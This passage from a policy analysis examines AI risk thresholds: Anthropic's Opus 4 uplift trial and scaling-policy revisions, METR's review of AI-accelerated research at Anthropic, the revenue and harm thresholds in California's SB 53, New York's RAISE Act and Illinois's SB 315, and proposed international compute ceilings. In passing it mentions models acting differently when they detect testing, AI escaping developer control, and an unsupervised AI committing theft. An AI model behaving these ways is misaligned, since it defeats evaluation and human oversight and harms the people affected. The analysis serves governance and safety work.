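The uncertainty is also large compared with the distance between the cutoffs. If the groups' scores were at opposite ends of their ranges, the ratio could be as low as 50 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.3 or as high as 76 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.3. Those extremes are unlikely, but a more moderate error could easily have put Opus 4 above 2.8. The model would also have exceeded a slightly lower cutoff of 2.5.

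Opus 4 was officially in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. It released Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, and Sonnet 4 without them. This was a reasonable use of a weak number, because the trial distinguished a model that helped a good deal from one that helped less, and Anthropic chose caution where doubt remained.

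Google DeepMind builds caution into its tests by setting "alert thresholds" below the level that would concern it, and investigates further when a model reaches one. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also recommends such margins, because estimates of rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range and give no clear line. But a developer still has to choose how wide to make the margin, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed because nobody knew how to measure it.

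### Ability compared with compute

Many critics of compute thresholds would prefer to regulate what a model can do, which is more closely tied to the harm. The Claude trial roughly measured whether people with a model wrote better plans for obtaining a weapon, while a count of operations gives no information about weapons. A test of ability can also catch the small, specialised models that Newsom warned about when he vetoed SB 1047.

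A trial's result is a much less exact measure than training compute. The European Commission expects developers to report training compute to within 30%, while the plausible results of the Claude trial differed by a factor of nearly five. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, as xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework. To repeat a trial, a regulator has to find new participants and obtain a version of the model without safeguards.

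A test also stops distinguishing capable models from dangerous ones once models get nearly everything right. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point. The company had written in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A developer can write harder tests, but each needs a new pass mark, and the old results don't help much in choosing it.

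These weaknesses matter less if compute only determines who has to run the tests, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and the results determine which safeguards a model needs. Test results are less exact than compute, but they are a better basis for choosing safeguards because they measure what a model can do, provided that someone other than the developer can question the thresholds it sets.

### Thresholds that changed as models improved

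A developer can revise its own thresholds at any time, and Anthropic, which publishes a changelog, has explained several such revisions. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching that level would now lead only to further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3.

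On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had been meant to stop most insiders from stealing a model, excluding only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons advice was a jailbreak available to large numbers of users, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument is plausible, but the timing suggests that Anthropic may have fitted the standard to the security it had ready.

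The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if other developers do not. It explains that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. OpenAI had similarly written in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

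In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, which he thinks is a reasonable main scenario, and ignores other ways it might help.

Mowshowitz now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will move the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. He accepts that developers should sometimes relax a threshold when they have good evidence, but wants them to need much stronger evidence when a model is about to cross it.

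## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If the models get good enough at this work, AI could improve so fast that new dangers arrive before anyone has tested for them. Several developers have therefore promised stronger safeguards once AI speeds up AI research by a certain factor. Anthropic uses a factor of two and announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold.

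### The developers' figures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a threshold for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which means faster growth in effective compute. A model that reached it would have needed at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. The policy's February 2026 rewrite described the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or only doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

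Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer names a base period by its dates. To meet the threshold, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

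OpenAI set a much higher threshold. Under its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, and the faster pace lasts several months. OpenAI gave four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example.

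No developer is known to have published a reason for its factor. Anthropic says it watches AI research in particular because its models are probably strongest there, their effect is easier to assess than in other fields, and faster AI progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they don't justify setting it at two. Two was probably chosen because "two years of progress in one" is easy to understand, though this is an inference.

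### A unit of progress

To say that progress has doubled, a developer first needs a unit to measure it in. Anthropic's example uses effective compute. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better methods triple what each operation achieves, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would give

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth

If training compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, doubling overall progress means tripling algorithmic progress, so Anthropic's factor of two and Google DeepMind's factor of three amount to the same speed.

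Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* also treats a threefold acceleration of software progress as the point at which AI becomes very dangerous. It suggests using a twofold acceleration as an early warning, which in Anthropic's example would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. By that standard, Anthropic's threshold would be reached only when AI is already very dangerous, too late to serve as an early warning.

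Faster progress also requires a much larger increase in the speed of researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing independently, estimates that doubling the speed of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's final estimate is around 10 times, with a wide margin of error. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower requirement, estimating that researchers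 working four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

Anthropic's April clarification therefore made a large practical difference, because if Anthropic had meant productivity, it would probably have crossed its threshold by the middle of 2026. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using this figure in several standard economic models, Kwa (2026) estimated in every case that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

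### A base rate

The choice of base period can determine whether a threshold has been crossed, even when everyone agrees on the data. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (timed by how long it takes a human expert) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update, puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year.

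Suppose that a developer's time horizon grows 30-fold in the following year. The table compares this with each base rate.

| Base rate | Growth in one year that counts as double | Speed of 30-fold growth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trend, 3.3-fold a year | 11-fold | 2.8 times the base rate | threshold met |
| Trend since 2024, 10-fold a year | 100-fold | 1.5 times the base rate | threshold not met |

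Both periods are reasonable. The longer one is less sensitive to a few unusual models, while the more recent one better reflects how developers work now. Measured against the original trend, even the tenfold growth since 2024 almost counts as a doubling. But Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around when developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, so a new kind of training may explain much of that change.

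Anthropic's current wording favours the stricter base rate, since it requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. This is an improvement on the fixed years 2018–2024, because progress that had already sped up for other reasons no longer counts towards the doubling. But someone still has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. If that happened in early 2025, for example, the fast progress later that year can't be part of the base rate.

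A threshold also depends on how long the faster pace has to last. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of progress in one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed forecasters about a longer and faster acceleration, in which effective compute grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. A longer period makes a lucky model release less likely to trigger the threshold, but at three times the old pace, six years' worth of progress would happen during a two-year wait for confirmation.

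### Anthropic's August report

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

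Anthropic's next report, in August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

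METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that the reviewers also thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". They were right about the wording, because a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than any realistic measurement error, yet it allowed Anthropic to report that it was below the threshold.

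### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published a much larger investigation on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

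METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Way of estimating | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
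| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The estimate of 1.4 could mean that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The result also depends on access to unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider limited to public models would have put Anthropic further below its threshold.

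METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI's share could still be enough to satisfy Anthropic's policy, which requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

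Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it didn't want to help other developers go faster. This is a real concern, since publishing ways to speed up research could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled whether the figure is right.

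The assessment shows that outsiders with good access can tell whether a developer has sped up considerably. They couldn't tell whether the speedup had passed a factor of two, because values just above and just below two fit the data almost equally well. The measurement may also get worse. METR found that models were nearing the maximum scores on many of Anthropic's tests, which can make progress appear to slow just as it accelerates. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

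### Anthropic's statement that it met the threshold

In early November Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company gives American regulators before it sells shares to the public. In the filing, according to Cotra, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

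Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the threshold had been met, but for different reasons. Because the policy used the word "expect", Anthropic could declare the threshold met without settling whether the measured figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

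It makes sense to let a forecast trigger safeguards, since new security measures can take longer to build than a new model. But the policy does not specify how far ahead Anthropic should look or how confident it has to be, and a company could expect a doubling next month or in three years. An expectation is also harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic had redacted the forecasts that METR saw. The amended filing therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to apply its threshold, but not that anyone else could have reached the same answer with it.

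The consequences were lighter than they would have been under the 2025 policy. Protection against the strongest state attackers is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. The outside review is the firmest commitment. When a risk report covers a model above the threshold and the public version omits important information, at least one outside organisation must receive a nearly complete version and publish its comments.

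### Whether two is a natural marker

The best argument for a threshold of two is that a doubling is large enough to matter in practice. If the pace of progress doubles, each of Anthropic's risk reports, which come out every three to six months, has to cover as much change as used to happen in six to twelve. A safeguard that takes a year to build has to work for models that would have been two years away at the previous pace. If Cotra is right that doubling progress takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work, a doubling is also a sign that AI has taken over much of that work. A threshold of 1.2 would be too easy to reach through a good year or a favourable set of tests.

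But nothing is known to change abruptly when progress reaches twice its old speed. Estimates for Anthropic rose gradually through 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The most important question is whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. That could begin at a speed-up of 1.5, or bottlenecks could prevent it even at three. According to Lorica, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding is more informative about the danger than whether the current speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1.

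The exact factor also matters more here than for many compute thresholds. Anthropic would probably have crossed a threshold of 1.5 by September 2026 but would probably still be below a threshold of three, and OpenAI's threshold of five is higher still. In Anthropic's example, with training compute growing at its usual rate, a fivefold acceleration requires algorithmic progress to be nine times as fast. If OpenAI waited for a fivefold acceleration before adding its strictest safeguards, it would add them very late.

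A threshold of two is reasonable for requiring an outside review, which is useful whether the true figure is 1.7 or 2.3, but it is poorly suited to a much heavier duty, such as halting development, because the best available measurement cannot show which side of the threshold a company is on. A series of thresholds with gradually stricter duties would depend less on any one estimate. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but version 3.4 contains none.

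## 2025 and 2026: revenue and harm figures in California, New York and Illinois

While AI companies were revising their own thresholds, three American states wrote new ones into law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require developers of the most advanced models to disclose more about how they guard against catastrophes. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, but replaced that bill's test of a model's cost with a test of its developer's revenue. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million a year.

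### Why the test moved from cost to size

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate advanced models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and sorts thresholds by what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees
- the cost of the model, in money or in training compute
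- the model's performance on tests
- the model's impact, for example its number of business users.

The experts advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. A threshold based on staff numbers or revenue may suit a law meant to protect startups, while test results fit better if the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability. The practical considerations they listed were how early a developer can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

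Revenue does well on all three criteria. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, accountants have settled rules for measuring it, and auditors can check it. Training cost does worse, since SB 1047 left developers to decide what the average price of computing was. The experts thought monetary cost was hard to calibrate across developers. Computing also gets cheaper every year, which weakens a cost threshold but has no direct effect on a revenue threshold.

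Yet the experts called general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable", because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown, and because a revenue threshold could also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

DeepSeek is a better argument against a compute threshold than against a revenue threshold. Its V3 model, on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

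6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a thirtieth of 10^26, so California's law would not cover the model however much DeepSeek earned.

### The $100 million revenue threshold of July 2025

Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in early July. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill would apply only to "a small number of well-resourced companies". At the time, the bill identified these companies only by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its opening findings justified the number by saying that it captured the current frontier and only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars". American bills rarely give a reason for 10^26, and the final law omits this one.

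On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that Wiener had agreed to a second condition, yearly revenue of more than $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that transparency rules should apply only to the largest developers. It suggested example thresholds of annual revenue "on the order of $100 million", or annual spending of around $1 billion on research and development or on capital. Anthropic said it had discussed these figures internally and invited startups to comment, but it published no calculation for either.

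The committee introduced the revenue condition in response to the experts' criticism of relying on compute alone, though the experts had also advised against thresholds based on the developer. The choice is still defensible, because the experts thought such a threshold might be suitable for sparing startups, and the compute condition excludes nearly all the large companies that are only experimenting with AI.

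California adopted the revenue test Anthropic had suggested but not the spending test. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. A developer with less than $100 million in revenue could pay for that only with money from investors or a parent company. The revenue condition therefore exempted well-funded companies that did not yet have many customers, rather than small companies in the ordinary sense. A startup that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on research and sold nothing would have met Anthropic's spending test, but it falls below any revenue threshold.

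### From $100 million to $500 million

Wiener raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in amendments dated 5 September. In its next analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others included dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not say who had asked for the higher threshold or why it was set at $500 million.

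The opponents did not explain it in their letters either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", because small companies can also build dangerous models. A higher revenue threshold makes that problem worse. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had objected to an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which SB 53 did not contain, and may have been thinking of SB 1047. The revenue threshold was most likely raised in ordinary bargaining, where a round number five times higher was an easy concession, but this is an inference.

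The same amendments created a second, lighter set of duties for developers below the revenue threshold. The effect on a developer with a model above 10^26 operations therefore depended on its revenue:

| Yearly revenue | Duties under the July amendments | Duties under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | none | basic |
| $100 million to $500 million | full | basic |
| Over $500 million | full | full |

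The change probably made no difference to any known developer when Newsom signed the bill. The company most likely to benefit was xAI, which had passed 10^26 with Grok-3 but had only a modest income from AI. But the final law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own, and xAI had merged with the social network X that March. The affiliates rule also stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The gap between $100 million and $500 million will matter more as smaller developers pass 10^26.

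Anthropic had supported SB 53 with its $500 million threshold, and the following year its own proposal for federal rules (Anthropic 2026) recommended covering developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic did not explain why its revenue figure had risen fivefold in 11 months, but the simplest explanation is that it had adopted the states' number. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's reporter thought a handful of startups arguably could, now that building a competitive model takes billions of dollars of capital.

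Anthropic's newer version improves on California's in two ways. Its spending test covers rich companies with few customers, and it adjusts the $500 million for inflation so that the figure does not shrink in real terms. Counting only revenue from AI is a more doubtful change. It addresses the experts' objection about large companies in other industries, but it loses much of the simplicity that made revenue attractive. For example, when Google shows an AI-written answer above its search results, it is unclear how much of the advertising income on that page comes from AI.

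### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two independent companies train identical models, each with 2 × 10^26 operations. One company had revenue of $400 million last year and the other had $600 million. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first is a "frontier developer" and the second is a "large frontier developer".

| Duty | $400 million | $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts with each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | yes | yes |
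| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | yes | yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | yes | yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model, including the role of outside evaluators | no | yes |
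| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | no | yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally | no | yes |
| Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

The last row may matter most. Both companies have to report incidents, but the section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine the smaller company for concealing a serious incident. Whistleblowers can still sue either company. The larger company's maximum penalty for each violation is about 0.17% of its yearly revenue.

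Identical models are equally able to help someone build a weapon, so the models' capabilities cannot justify the different duties. The number of people using each model could, since higher revenue usually means more users. What each company can afford is a weak justification here, because each spent about $278 million on computing for one training run, at the same prices as before, and a safety framework costs very little by comparison.

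The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the smaller company's revenue jumped to $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Established companies rarely grow that fast, but successful AI companies sometimes do. A spending test would often cover such a company earlier, because the company has to pay for chips before it can sell what they produce.

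### New York's first version and its amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Wiener had expanded SB 53. The act used training costs to determine which developers it covered. It defined a frontier model, as SB 1047 had, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Its duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

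The bill also had a separate figure for distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model too if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. On the same assumptions as before, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about

(2.5 × 10^6) × (1.44 × 10^18) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

This was one twenty-eighth of the main compute threshold, and an attempt to close the loophole that Curl later pointed out in California's law. But a startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had no duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model, because the startup had not spent $100 million in total. The $5 million figure therefore mainly extended the bill to smaller models from companies it already covered.

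Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Legislators introduced the amendment in January, and it became law in March. The amended act replaces the training costs with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California.

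| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, final | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^26 |
| Money | training cost over $100 million | training cost over $100 million | revenue over $500 million for full duties | revenue over $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries | "mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more | more than 50 | more than 50 |
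| Damage | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The drafters seem to have borrowed penalties from one another. New York's original penalties of $10 million and $30 million are 10% and 30% of $100 million, so they look like SB 1047's percentages applied to the cheapest model that bill would have covered. The amendment then divided both by ten, which lowered the penalty for a first violation to California's $1 million. Nobody has published this explanation, but it fits the numbers better than any estimate of what it would take to deter a large AI company.

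### Illinois and the case for copying

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws as part of a push for a national framework built by the states (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws look like an "intentionally coordinated set". Illinois's main addition is a mandatory independent audit of developers' safety practices, which no other state requires. California had planned a similar requirement for 2030, but Wiener dropped it in the amendments that raised the revenue threshold.

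More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three states' laws and reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

A state can have good reason to copy another state's threshold. A developer that sells its model across the country has to work out its status under every state's law. With a shared threshold, it can do this once and reuse most of its documents. A state also gains little by exempting a developer that another state covers. If New York had kept its original test, a developer with $400 million in revenue and a $150 million model would have escaped California's full duties but would still have had to write a safety plan for New York. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it has to consider similar thresholds elsewhere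 and follow federal ones where they suit the law's purpose.

This argument supports using the same number as other states, whatever that number is. A shared threshold of $200 million would have saved developers as much paperwork, so New York's adoption of $500 million is not evidence that California chose well. A legislator who cites several states with the same figure is still relying on one unexplained decision of September 2025. Copying also makes a mistake harder to correct, because the first state to change its threshold loses the benefit of uniformity.

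The shared figures also save companies less than they appear to. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California gives them 15 days, so a company covered by both has to be ready for the shorter deadline. Illinois's audits add a cost that a shared definition doesn't reduce.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The harm figures do a different job from the compute and revenue thresholds. They define the dangers that a developer has to consider, and have no effect on which developers the law covers. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

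- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

In early July 2025, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act used harm thresholds of about 100 victims and $1 billion in damage (Carnegie Endowment 2025). The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, dated 16 July, defended this as a "high threshold" that captured "only the most dire situations". The amendments attached to the same analysis cut the number of victims to 50. The committee explained the new revenue condition at some length but did not discuss this change. No one is known to have published a reason for 50, for the earlier 100, or for doubling the $500 million damage threshold in SB 1047.

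In the definition, a threshold of 100 victims or $1 billion in damage equates one victim with $10 million, and a threshold of 50 victims or the same damage equates one victim with $20 million. American government departments typically value preventing one death at around $13 million when weighing the costs and benefits of a new rule, so both versions are roughly consistent with official practice. This is probably a coincidence, because the drafters never mention such a calculation and the law counts a serious injury the same as a death.

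The law requires more than 50 victims and counts both deaths and serious injuries, so an attack that killed 49 people and badly injured two would meet the threshold, although 50 deaths alone would not. As with SB 1047's damage figure, the exact number matters little before an incident, because a developer that tests whether its model gives expert help with nerve agents has to run the same tests wherever the threshold is set.

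The casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk can affect whether a developer has to report an incident. Developers must report some events regardless of the number of victims, including a loss of control over a model that injures one person. But if a terrorist used a model's advice to kill 30 people with a chemical weapon, the developer would have to report the attack only if it counted as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and could argue that 30 deaths do not meet the definition. A much lower figure for reporting than for risk assessment would have made sense for a state that wants to learn from smaller attacks before a larger one happens.

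For risk assessment, the choice of 50 victims needs little defence, because a developer's safety framework would hardly differ if the law referred to 17 or 150. A threshold of one or two would have covered ordinary crimes, and a threshold of 100,000 would have excluded almost everything except pandemics and nuclear weapons.

A less noticed change of wording probably mattered more than the cut from 100 to 50. In July the definition covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The trade groups complained that this vastly expanded the bill, and the final law mentions only a single incident. Suppose an AI system working without supervision stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year. The total would be $2 billion, but the developer could say that these were 200,000 incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold.

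## Ceilings proposed for an international agreement

So far, laws have used compute thresholds to decide which developers must take steps such as filing a report or testing a model. Some researchers want governments to agree to ban training any model above a certain amount of compute. They fear that a developer could build artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, and lose control of it.

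Mistakes in the number do more harm when the threshold is a ban. If a reporting threshold is three times too high, a government hears about some models months late, and if it is three times too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Officials can correct either mistake the following year. A ceiling on training that is too high could permit the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and then it would be too late to lower it. A ceiling that is too low forbids useful models, and the mistake is hard to notice because nobody sees what those models would have done. Like Heim and Koessler, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only as a filter, but under a ban compute alone determines whether a model may be trained.

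### The proposed figures

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI through international agreements. Four of them come with figures:

- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
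- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for a "pause button" on large training runs
- *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan whose lead author is Andrea Miotti
- Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay by the director of the Future of Life Institute.

| Proposal | Training ban above (FLOP) | Oversight above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed (FLOP per second) |
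|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | monitoring above 16 H100 chips, or 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^19, oversight above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^20, oversight above 10^18 |

The 10^25 entry is doubtful. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as a figure that other regulatory proposals often cite, and they write that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny", not a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers and may know that the group intended a ban, but their section on thresholds does not argue for one at 10^25.

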